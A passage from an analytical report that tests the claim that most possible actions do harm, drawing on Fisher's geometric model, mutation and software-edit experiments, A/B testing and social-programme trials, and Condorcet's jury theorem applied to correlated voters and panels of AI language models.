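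*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists two of the simplifying assumptions behind this argument: there is a single best combination of traits, and each mutation moves any organism by the same amount in the same direction. The geometry is also an assumption, and *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (Belavkin, 2025) shows that the argument depends heavily on it. In Fisher's space, the region closer to the optimum than the organism is a ball of limited size, while the region further away is unlimited. But genetic codes are finite strings of letters, and the natural distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. In a space of such strings, the region further from the optimum can be the smaller one.

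A panel of ten on-off switches, each with one correct position, is a simple space of this kind. If three switches are wrong, flipping one at random helps 30% of the time. If eight are wrong, it helps 80% of the time, and flipping all ten is certain to help because it leaves only two wrong. So the largest step can be the best one when the present state is bad enough. Stove's remark that almost any innovation would improve anthropology could be true of a panel like this, but not of Fisher's model, where a random step has at best an even chance of helping.

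### How to count possible actions

To say what share of actions is harmful, we need a rule for what counts as one action and how much weight each gets. Suppose the panel has ten dials instead of switches. Each dial has eight positions, one of them correct, and eight of the dials are set wrongly. If we describe each dial only as "right" or "wrong", it is equivalent to a switch, and changing one at random helps 80% of the time. If we instead list all eight positions for the same panel in the same starting state, turning a random dial to a random new position corrects it 11% of the time, moves it from one wrong position to another 69% of the time, and spoils a correct setting 20% of the time.

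A defender of step 1 can fairly reject the first description, because a person who doesn't know the right setting could follow the instruction "turn this dial to 5" but not "put this dial right". The list should therefore describe actions in terms that a person could act on without knowing the results.

We should also decide what counts as success before looking at the results. Dawkins imagines a philosopher who objects that we decide only afterwards what a random lump of cells is good for. A lump that flies badly might burrow well, or be good at clutching oily rags. Dawkins replies that the test is fixed in advance, just as the manufacturer fixed the number that opens the lock. Any animal or plant must at least stay alive long enough for some of its kind to reproduce, and almost no random lump would pass that test.

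These two rules still leave the weights open. Fisher did not discuss how likely different mutations are, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, and worked out only the chance that a mutation of a given size helps. An overall share requires a decision about the sizes. For the organism with 100 traits at distance 1, allow every step up to a length of 0.6:

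- If every length is equally likely, about 13% of steps help.
- If lengths between 0.006 and 0.06 are together as likely as lengths between 0.06 and 0.6, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 31% help.
- If every point within reach is equally likely, fewer than 0.2% help, because nearly all of a ball's volume in 100 dimensions is close to its surface.

Each of these could count as "choosing at random", and nothing about the organism favours one over the others. All three figures are below one half, and they would stay there for any other choice of lengths as long as the directions were random. This supports the claim that most possible actions make things worse, but not odds of a million to one, which can appear or vanish depending on the choice of weights.

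In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges raises a more basic objection to several arguments of this type, including creationist arguments about proteins and the argument that nearly all possible artificial minds would be dangerous. We can predict an outcome from the proportion of bad options in a large space only if something picks from that space at random. Gyges compares this reasoning to a misuse of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that any two methods of optimisation perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but some methods work much better than others in practice because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems.

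Step 2 of the five-step argument is meant to answer this objection. If actors of low intelligence cannot tell good actions from bad ones, their choices may resemble a random draw from all possible actions. But people who cannot judge consequences may still copy their neighbours, follow habits or do what they were taught, and none of these is choosing at random. We need evidence about people to know how they choose, and counting the possible actions is not enough.

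### Actions that make no difference

Most of the things a person could do at a given moment neither help nor harm anyone. The visitor to the kitchen could also hum, count the tiles or stand on one leg. If we add ninety such actions to the original eleven, only nine of the 101 are harmful, so step 1 is false as stated.

Stove guarded against this with a condition. His odds for a person who tries to improve society apply only "if he changes [human societies] at all". With the same condition, Step 1 becomes the claim that most actions that make a difference make things worse.

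This version supports almost the same conclusion. With salt still worth 5 points and every other jar −2, a random choice among the original eleven actions changes the soup by −13/11, or about −1.2 points on average. With the ninety idle actions included, the average is −13/101, or about −0.13. Actions worth zero bring the average closer to zero but cannot change its sign. They do reduce the total harm, so if most of what people do is idle, even a very large number of random actors may do only a little damage.

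### Working solutions close to one another

Dawkins's scrambled swallow is also a poor picture of how people usually change things. Reformers alter something that already works and rarely reassemble a society at random. Gyges writes that most things that work are similar to other things that work. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike. Either one is extremely unlikely to form from scratch by chance, but changing one into the other is fairly easy. Gyges likens the creationist calculation to arguing that people cannot live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

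This is a good objection to any version of step 1 that starts from the share of conceivable arrangements that work. It is less effective against Fisher's model, which already assumes that good solutions are close together. In the model, fitness changes smoothly, every point near the optimum is nearly as good, and each step starts from an organism that works. Even so, more than half of random steps make the organism worse.

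Being close to a good solution mainly affects how bad a wrong step is. A small random change to a good recipe usually makes the soup slightly worse, whereas a random mixture of ingredients would probably be inedible. Closeness also makes it possible to reach much better solutions in small steps, but only if something keeps the good steps and drops the bad ones, as natural selection does. Without such a filter, someone who takes random steps near a good solution tends to drift away from it.

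### Unknown long-run effects

So far, this report has assumed that the visitor affects total welfare only through the soup. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the idea that most of the moral importance of an action lies in effects that nobody can foresee. Its example is a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays or speeds up many other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so the drive may lead to the birth of somebody who would not otherwise have existed. Everything that this person and their descendants do then follows partly from the drive.

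Some of these effects are deaths. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal one. As the number of altered lives grows, a single drive will eventually cause many deaths that would not otherwise have happened and, by the same reasoning, prevent many others. MacAskill and Mogensen hold that we have no more reason to expect harms than benefits from such effects.

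If they are right, step 1 fails as a claim about how many actions do harm. Suppose an action lowers welfare by 2 points in the short run, and its unforeseeable effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The action then has a 50.08% chance of doing harm overall. Nearly every action, whether adding salt or adding soap powder, would be about as likely to do good as harm. This objection also conflicts with the previous one about idle actions, because even humming could delay somebody by a few milliseconds, so hardly any action would be neutral in the end.

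The defender can give up the count and keep the average. In the example, the unforeseeable effects average zero, so the expected effect of the action is still −2. A population of people who choose such actions still has a negative expected effect, even though we could say almost nothing about the sign of any one person's total. Unforeseeable effects that are equally likely to be good or bad therefore damage step 1 without damaging step 3. (The law of large numbers offers less help here than it did with the soup. With a standard deviation of 1,000, a million independent actors of this type would have an expected total of −2 million and a standard deviation of 1 million, so their total would still be positive about 2% of the time.)

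A bolder defender might deny that the long-run effects balance. If a society is like Stove's television, random disturbances should damage it more often than they improve it, and the damage may last. This is plausible for a disturbance such as a fire in a city's archive, but that lasting harm is foreseeable and belongs in the ordinary estimate of the action's effects. The drive to the supermarket, by contrast, replaces some future people with others, and nobody has a reason to think that the first group would have been better drivers, parents or neighbours than the second. Staying at home also helps to determine who will exist, and we have no way of telling which choice is better in the long run.

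MacAskill and Mogensen were concerned with moral views on which doing harm is worse than failing to do good. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns a dollar, and the result either saves a stranger's life or kills somebody. On these views one should not roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But if every drive to the supermarket is like a roll of the dice, the same views imply that we should do as little as possible. They treat this as a difficulty for such views, and think the most promising solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future.

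The argument does support the claim that nearly all actions are harmful in one sense, since almost anything a person does will eventually cause somebody a loss. In this sense almost everyone harms others, including the wisest people as much as the most foolish, but that gives no reason to expect either group to lower total welfare.

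## Which actions are actually chosen, and how often they do harm

Even if most possible actions do harm, a person may seldom choose the harmful ones. Rare gains can also outweigh frequent losses, as they did when the salt was worth 30 points.

To see when this happens, we can group the terms of the expected effect, $\sum_a p(a)\,v(a)$. Let $p_+$ be the probability that an actor does something helpful and $G$ the average gain when that happens, and let $p_-$ and $L$ be the probability and average size of a loss. Then

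$$E=p_+G-p_-L,$$

which is negative only if $p_-/p_+$ is greater than $G/L$. If gains are on average five times as large as losses, an actor can do harm four times as often as good and still raise the total.

Suppose a machine has a hundred levers. Ninety-nine of them lose 1 point each, and one gains 200. Pulling a lever at random has an expected effect of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 200 = +1.01 points, although 99% of the available actions do harm. If ninety-nine levers instead gain 1 point each and one loses 200, the expected effect is −1.01 points, although 99% of the actions help.

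Knowing about a single lever can also make the average outcome positive. A warning label on the lever that loses 200 would raise the average from −1.01 to +1 for anyone who heeds it, even if they know nothing else about the machine.

### Why poor judges seldom choose at random

Someone choosing at random would be as likely to put a hand in the fire as beside it. People who can't work out an action's consequences have other ways of choosing, which usually make them less likely to pick the worst options.

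People choose some actions out of habit. If a habitual action had badly hurt the person doing it, that person would probably have stopped, so most habits are at least tolerable for whoever has them. This doesn't protect other people, since somebody can pour used engine oil into a stream for decades without noticing any ill effect.

Another is feedback. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. A cat would claw at everything until it happened to open the box, and over repeated trials it got out faster. Thorndike saw no sign that the cats understood the mechanism.

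The kitchen visitor could learn in the same way. Suppose the visitor seasons a fresh pot every day, never repeats a jar that the diners disliked, and keeps using the salt after finding it. For the first ten days, the chance of using salt on day $t$ is $t/10$, so the expected effect that day is $0.7t-2$. This is −1.3 on the first day, as before, but becomes positive on the third. The expected running total becomes positive on the fifth.

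People also copy each other and follow inherited rules. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause illness years later. Cooks can follow the recipe safely without understanding it. If a cook judges by taste and skips the tedious steps, the food may slowly poison the family, and the illness would appear too late for that cook to learn why the steps were needed.

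### How an actor can be worse than random

Copying can spread mistakes too. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) reviewed the advice given to parents between 1940 and 2002 on babies' sleeping positions. For nearly half a century, many experts recommended putting babies on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death, so parents who picked a position at random would have done better than parents who followed this advice. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review of the evidence available in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

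An actor who makes systematic errors can do worse than one who chooses at random. The random kitchen visitor averages −1.3, but one who is certain that the sugar is salt, and always acts on that belief, averages −2. To do worse than random, an actor has to favour the harmful options, which takes a wrong belief or a bad motive as well as a lack of knowledge.

Incentives can give people a motive to do harm. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail. The historian Michael Vann found that people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, and that some people raised rats. An intelligent rat-catcher would have found this scheme sooner than a stupid one, so under a perverse incentive people with better judgement can do more harm.

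Power works differently because it changes the sizes of the effects. If it made every effect ten times as large, the expected effect would also be ten times as large and would keep its sign. But a larger action can also overshoot, as a long step does in Fisher's model. Suppose a room is 1 degree too cold, and somebody who doesn't know this turns the heating up or down at random. If the control moves the temperature by half a degree, the room is equally likely to end up half a degree closer to the right temperature or half a degree further from it, so the average effect is zero. If the control moves the temperature by 5 degrees and the person understands no more than before, the room ends up either 4 degrees too warm or 6 degrees too cold, which is 4 degrees worse on average.

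### How often random changes do harm to living things

Biologists have good data on mutations, a kind of change that occurs without regard to its consequences. They usually measure harm as slower growth or reproduction, which is much narrower than a loss of total welfare.

In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted DNA at more than 100,000 places in the *E. coli* genome, usually disabling the gene they hit. They then let the mutants compete, using those whose insertions should make no difference as a baseline. In the ancestral strain, 20.5% of insertions were harmful, 6.8% were beneficial, and the rest had no clear effect. Most random changes of this kind therefore do no measurable harm, but the harmful ones outnumber the beneficial ones three to one.

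After 15,000 generations of adaptation to the same conditions, the share of insertions that were beneficial had fallen to 3.2%, as Fisher's model predicts. The harmful share had hardly changed, at 19.6%, so harmful insertions outnumbered beneficial ones by about six to one. Most of the insertions that had helped the ancestor made no difference to its descendants.

Random mutations harm viruses more. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán, 2009) compared 45 mutants of one virus and 42 of another, each with one random single-letter change, with the unmutated virus. The changes were lethal in 20% and 29% of cases, and the surviving mutants grew 13% and 10% more slowly on average. If a lethal change counts as a loss of 100%, the expected effects are −30% and −36%. Even in the first virus, where fewer changes were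 lethal, the lethal ones account for two thirds of the expected loss.

These results cast doubt on Stove's inference that uninformed changes would almost certainly damage a society because it is complex. The genome of *E. coli* is about 850 times as long as the longer of these two viral genomes, yet random insertions reduce the bacterium's fitness by only 3% on average, according to an estimate cited by Domingo-Calap and colleagues. They attribute the fragility of viruses to small genomes with little redundancy. A larger system can have spare parts and alternative routes, and one change is a smaller fraction of the whole.

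Random changes can look harmless if the worst ones are lost before their effects are measured. Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025), in *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, treated seeds of thale cress, a small weed, with a chemical that caused about 25 mutations in the coding regions of each genome. They bred the plants for several generations and then planted 4,320 of the descendants in a field in Maryland. The average effect of a mutation was close to zero in a line that grew fairly well there, and slightly positive in a line that grew badly. But lethal and very harmful mutations had been lost during the breeding. The method also measures only the average effect, not the share of mutations that did harm.

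The share of mutations found to be harmful also depends heavily on the cut-off for harm. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* counts a mutation as harmful only if its effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and finds that 33% to 40% of mutations are harmful or lethal and 0.5% to 1.5% are beneficial. *Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts* pools 26 studies of viruses, counts any measured loss as harm, and puts the harmful share at 66.8%. For yeast, one estimate is that 0.1% to 1.8% of mutations have a discernible effect on fitness, but *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that only 6% of single-letter changes have no effect on growth. Whether most random changes count as having no effect therefore depends partly on how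 small an effect the experimenters can detect.

Whether an action does harm also depends on the circumstances. None of the 94 mutations tested in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* was harmful in every strain and environment, and none was beneficial in all of them. The share of harmful mutations ranged from 0% to 59% across strains.

Even unguided changes don't all occur equally often. In ordinary *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter mutations belong to a class called transitions, compared with 33% if all such changes were equally likely. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, deleted DNA repair genes to produce strains in which transitions made up anywhere from 2% to 97% of these mutations. They measured the effects of about a hundred single mutations in each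 strain against that strain's own ancestor. Strains that made more transitions than ordinary *E. coli* had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations than strains that mostly made the other class. In a rich broth, the median mutation slowed growth by 17.5% in one strain and sped it up by 2.5% in another, so changing $p(a)$ in the formula was enough to change the sign of the typical effect. Sane and colleagues propose that ordinary *E. coli* had already acquired many of the beneficial transitions available to it, so more beneficial mutations remained in the less explored class.

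### How often random edits break software

Random edits to working programs do harm more often than random insertions in *E. coli*. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen pieces of code in 22 programs. They then ran each program's test suite, a set of checks that the original program passed. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed every test, so about 63% of edits did harm by this measure. In the most fragile program, only 21.2% passed. The edits used only code already in the program, and they affected only code that the tests ran.

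The original program passes every test, so the tests cannot show that an edit improved it, just as no change can improve on Dawkins's open lock. But an edit can still fix a bug that the tests do not check for. Schulte and colleagues planted such bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that still passed the tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the planted bug.

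The failure rate also depends on how strict the tests are. About 73% of random edits to a simple sorting program failed tests that checked the order of the output, while about 15% failed tests that required only that the program compile and run without crashing.

Petke, Alexander and colleagues repeated the exercise on ten Java programs with up to half a million lines of code in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (2023). Depending on the program, 12% to 34% of single edits to statements (complete instructions) passed the tests. When they edited whole lines of text instead, about a third as many variants passed. The rate of harm therefore depended heavily on how they divided the program into possible actions.

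Sequences of five random edits passed 2% to 6% of the time. If each edit had the same independent chance of causing a failure, only 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%, of these sequences would have passed even in the most tolerant program. Harm accumulated with more edits, but more slowly than independent failures would imply, probably because some parts of a program tolerate almost any edit.

### Guided edits compared with random ones

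In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) compared random and guided editing of the same program, a Java video tool. For the guided edits, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early language model, rewrite blocks of code using prompts with different amounts of detail.

| Editor | Edits | Valid Java | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
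| Random changes to existing statements | 967 | 869 | 91 (9%) |
| Random insertion of commands such as "return" | 860 | 860 | 166 (19%) |
| Model, bare prompt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, prompt with project name and format | 645 | 463 | 292 (45%) |
| Model, same prompt plus an example | 606 | 456 | 230 (38%) |

With a suitable prompt, the model did much better than random editing, although more than half of its edits still failed. With the bare prompt, it did worse than random editing because the software that read its replies could not interpret any of them as code. The cause was a systematic mismatch in format rather than an inability to write Java, and a few lines of instructions fixed most of the problem.

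Brownlee and colleagues also searched for edits that made the program faster. The model with the project-name prompt produced 164 improvements in 990 attempts, and random changes to statements produced 71. But the largest gain came from a random change, which saved 508 milliseconds, compared with 395 for the model's best edit.

### How often deliberate changes fail

Many large companies test changes to their websites on real users through online controlled experiments, or A/B tests. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the existing page, which serves as the baseline, or to a changed version. The company then compares the two groups over the same period on a chosen metric, such as revenue. The metric measures what the company wants to increase, so a change that makes money by misleading customers can count as a success.

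Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on such experiments, and his colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of well-designed tests improved the metric they were meant to improve, according to Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*. According to slides on Microsoft's experiments by Dmitriev (2016), a third of the ideas made no statistically significant difference and another third made things significantly worse. Chance cannot explain that many harmful ideas, because the usual statistical test would class only about 2.5% of them as harmful if none had any real effect.

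About half of the ideas that made a clear difference did harm, even though professionals had believed in them enough to build them. That share is lower than for random mutations in *E. coli*, but the two systems are too different for the comparison to show how much judgement helps. Measuring that would require testing random changes to Microsoft's pages as well.

Other companies report more failures. Lenny Distilled's *Most experiments fail* quotes Kohavi as putting the failure rate at about 66% at Microsoft as a whole, 85% at its search engine Bing and 92% at Airbnb. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) lists 90% for Netflix and Booking.com and as much as 96.1% for Google. A change counts as a failure here if it did not improve the metric, so these figures include changes that made no difference and do not show that nine ideas in ten do harm.

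Failure rates vary partly because some products were better to begin with. Kohavi says his team had already optimised Bing for a long time. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) gives failure rates of 70% for promising ideas in general and 80% to 90% in well-optimised systems. This fits the conditional version of Stove's argument, in which changes are more likely to fail when existing arrangements are good.

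Some of the reported successes are also false. GrowthBook, which sells software for these tests, estimates that 22% of apparent successes are false positives when only 10% of ideas succeed. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas really work and the tests detect 80 of them. If 2.5% of the other 900 appear to succeed by chance, then about 22 of the 102 apparent successes are false, or 22%.

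These rates don't give the average effect, because they leave out how large each effect is. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects* reports that small changes to Google's colour scheme were worth more than $200 million a year, and that there is no strong correlation between the effort an idea takes and its value. If a company made one change worth $200 million and ninety-nine that each lost $1 million, it would still be $101 million ahead.

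Social programmes have a similar record. In a 1987 essay, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "Iron Law of Evaluation", which holds that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero. He also proposed a "Stainless Steel Law", which holds that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Rossi based these laws on experience rather than a formal count.

Later reviews did count the results. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, looked at 90 educational programmes that a federal research institute had tested in randomised trials. It found that 11 had positive effects and 79 had weak effects or none. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) examined 141 large educational trials in Britain and the United States, with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was small but positive, at 0.06 standard deviations,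 so Rossi's law was a little too pessimistic for education.

These trials usually compare a programme with what the comparison group would ordinarily receive. A new reading scheme with no measured effect may teach children as well as their normal lessons do, so it isn't necessarily worse than no lessons. But if the scheme costs more, the extra money is a loss that test scores don't measure. A population of reformers whose programmes have an average effect of zero before costs will therefore do net harm once costs are counted.

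Some programmes do harm even before we count their costs. "Scared Straight" programmes, for example, take young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined the results of randomised trials and found that these visits raised the odds of later offending by about two thirds compared with doing nothing.

All these trials cover a narrow selection of possible actions. Somebody had to think of each website change or programme, believe it would help, persuade others to pay for it and consider it worth testing. The results are evidence about the plans of educated professionals and show little about what people with poor judgement would do, or about ordinary actions that nobody would think to test.

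### Extreme harms from well-meant action

A success rate can also mislead when a few very large effects dominate the total. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, believe that the best charitable projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy right tail. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the usual reasons for believing in it also support a heavy left tail, in which a few projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures.

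They argue that a project aimed at a very important goal may crowd out somebody more competent by discouraging them from pursuing it. If the goal would have been reached without the project but is missed because of it, the loss is as large as the gain would have been. This argument uses the actor's absence as the baseline, as in Norcross's bystander case.

Another argument is that a project's effect often depends on many factors multiplied together, such as the number of people reached, the share who take part and the benefit to each. Products of many independent factors tend to have heavy tails. If every factor is positive, the effect is positive too. But if one is negative, the others magnify the harm just as they would have magnified the benefit. For example, if a treatment turns out to be poisonous, a charity that is good at reaching people will harm more of them.

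Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that we should judge a type of project by its worst cases as well as its best. A type could be net harmful even if almost every project of that type does good. Preventing one disastrous project could likewise be among the most valuable things a person can do.

Even if the left tail is heavy, it may not outweigh the right one, and trials are poorly suited to finding out whether it does. Suppose that 999 projects in a thousand each gain 1 point and the remaining one loses 2,000. The average effect is about −1, but anyone who evaluates a hundred projects at random has a 90% chance of seeing only successes. A sample of that size would miss equally rare, enormous gains just as often.

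It can be hard to tell whether even a known disaster did net harm. From the 1970s, governments and aid agencies in Bangladesh promoted shallow tube wells to replace surface water full of dangerous microbes. Water from many of the wells turned out to contain arsenic. Allan Smith and colleagues estimated in 2000 that between 35 and 77 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water, and called it the largest poisoning of a population in history. To decide whether the wells did net harm, we would have to weigh the harm from arsenic against the deaths from infection that the wells prevented. We would also have to choose whether to compare the wells with the old surface water or with wells tested for arsenic.

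## Adding more poor judges: voting and acting alone

A hundred random visitors with a hundred pots of soup do about a hundred times as much damage as one. But a group often produces only one result. A jury returns one verdict, and a village either builds a dam or doesn't. Adding members then makes a good result more or less likely, depending on how the group turns its members' judgements into a decision.

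### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analysed majority voting in 1785. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing it. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that learning that one voter is right tells us nothing about the others. With an odd number $n$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

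$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls towards 0.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
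|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In a large enough group, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to $p$, so even a slight tendency to be right or wrong decides the outcome. According to a bound in *Odds Law* (2026), 1,001 voters who are each right 60% of the time will produce a wrong majority less than once in 400 million group decisions. If they are each right 40% of the time, a correct majority is just as rare.

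Ignorance alone doesn't put voters in the last column, which seems to support the claim that a larger population of poor judges does more harm. Voters who know nothing about a yes/no question and guess are right half the time, however many there are.

Judges who are known to be worse than chance are also useful, because we can reverse their verdict. Anyone who does the opposite of what the 101 voters in the last column recommend will be right 98% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how much a particular vote tells us. If the majority wins by $d$ votes, the probability that it is right is

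$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}.$$

When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority that wins by five votes is right only 12% of the time, so the losing answer is right 88% of the time. Once we know the margin, the size of the group makes no difference, so a vote of 8 to 3 is as informative as one of 53 to 48.

In practice, reversing a vote requires somebody to know that the voters are worse than chance on that question. Parents in 1970 could have done well by reversing the experts' advice on babies' sleeping positions, but they had no reason to think the experts were wrong. Reversal is also much less useful when there are more than two answers. If a village of bad judges votes to dig its well at one of ten sites, rejecting that site still leaves nine.

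### Unequal judges and more than two answers

Adding voters who are better than chance can make a group less accurate if they are less able than the existing members. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. With a hundred such colleagues, the majority is right about 98% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes this pattern, in which accuracy falls at first as weaker voters join. But accuracy may not recover if each newcomer is closer to pure guessing than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a growing group's accuracy can then sink towards one half.

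A large group can also succeed with many bad judges in it. If the votes are independent and the average accuracy stays above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if 60% of voters are right 70% of the time and the other 40% are right 40% of the time, the average is 58%, which is enough.

When a question has many possible answers, voters can be wrong most of the time and still choose well together, as long as the correct answer is more popular than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70% of its answers are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each gets 7%, and the correct answer easily wins a large vote. If those wrong answers are all the same, a larger vote makes that answer more certain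 to win.

### Correlated errors

Voters are rarely independent, even if they vote in secret and never discuss the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons, including shared evidence, concepts and distractions such as heat or noise. Whatever misleads one voter will probably mislead others too.

Suppose the evidence is sound in three trials out of four, and each juror is right 70% of the time in those trials. In the remaining trial a convincing witness is lying, and each juror is right 30% of the time. Overall, each juror is right 60% of the time. A very large jury is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding more jurors cannot raise this figure because they all hear the same witness.

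A simple way to measure the problem is the correlation $\rho$ between voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the voters are always right or wrong together. If each of $K$ voters has accuracy $p$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the share of correct votes has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr],$$

as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the variances and covariances of the votes. For independent voters the variance is just $p(1-p)/K$. The share of correct votes in the correlated group therefore varies as much as it would with

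$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. This is the *effective group size*. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 101 has an effective size of 101/11, or about 9.2, and no group can exceed $1/\rho$, or 10.

We can estimate how often the majority is right by using a normal distribution with this variance, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does. At a correlation of 0.1, the majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, compared with 2%. So correlation removes much of the benefit of adding good judges and much of the harm of adding bad ones.

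The effective size doesn't determine the majority's accuracy exactly, because groups with the same average correlation can differ in how their errors are linked. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes voters who sometimes all copy a common signal and otherwise vote independently. If they copy it 10% of the time, every pair again has a correlation of 0.1. But if the signal and each independent vote are right 60% of the time, the majority vote of 101 voters is right about 94% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94, where 0.98 is the majority's accuracy when they vote independently.

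### Votes among AI models

Researchers often ask several AI language models the same question and take a majority vote. These experiments are a convenient test of Condorcet's theorem because researchers can compare thousands of votes with known answers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models released in 2024 or 2025 by seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models had an effective size of 2.18. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas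 the expected number if their errors were independent was less than one.

The panel's vote was more accurate than a model chosen at random, which would be right 67.5% of the time on average, but only slightly more accurate than the best model, which was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Removing one model raised the panel's accuracy in six cases out of nine. However, we can identify the best model only by checking its answers, and someone who can't do that may still prefer to take a vote.

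*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai measured correlation on an underlying scale of judgement rather than on the votes themselves, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Kohli's. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their model of voting, if each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge.

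Asking the same model three times helped very little in their experiment, because it nearly always repeated its verdict. Other tests of repeated sampling gave better results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined published results for 14 pairings of a model with a set of test questions. A single run was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a vote over five runs 74.7%. Repetition can help only if a model's answers vary between runs, which may explain the difference.

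Small committees of different judges have had mixed results:

- In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of one model, each given different information, classified speakers at council meetings. They were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time.
- In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voting on medical questions were right 88.0% of the time, against 88.3% for the best one. The best possible committee, chosen with hindsight, had four members and reached 89.4%.
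- In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models predicted movements in share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

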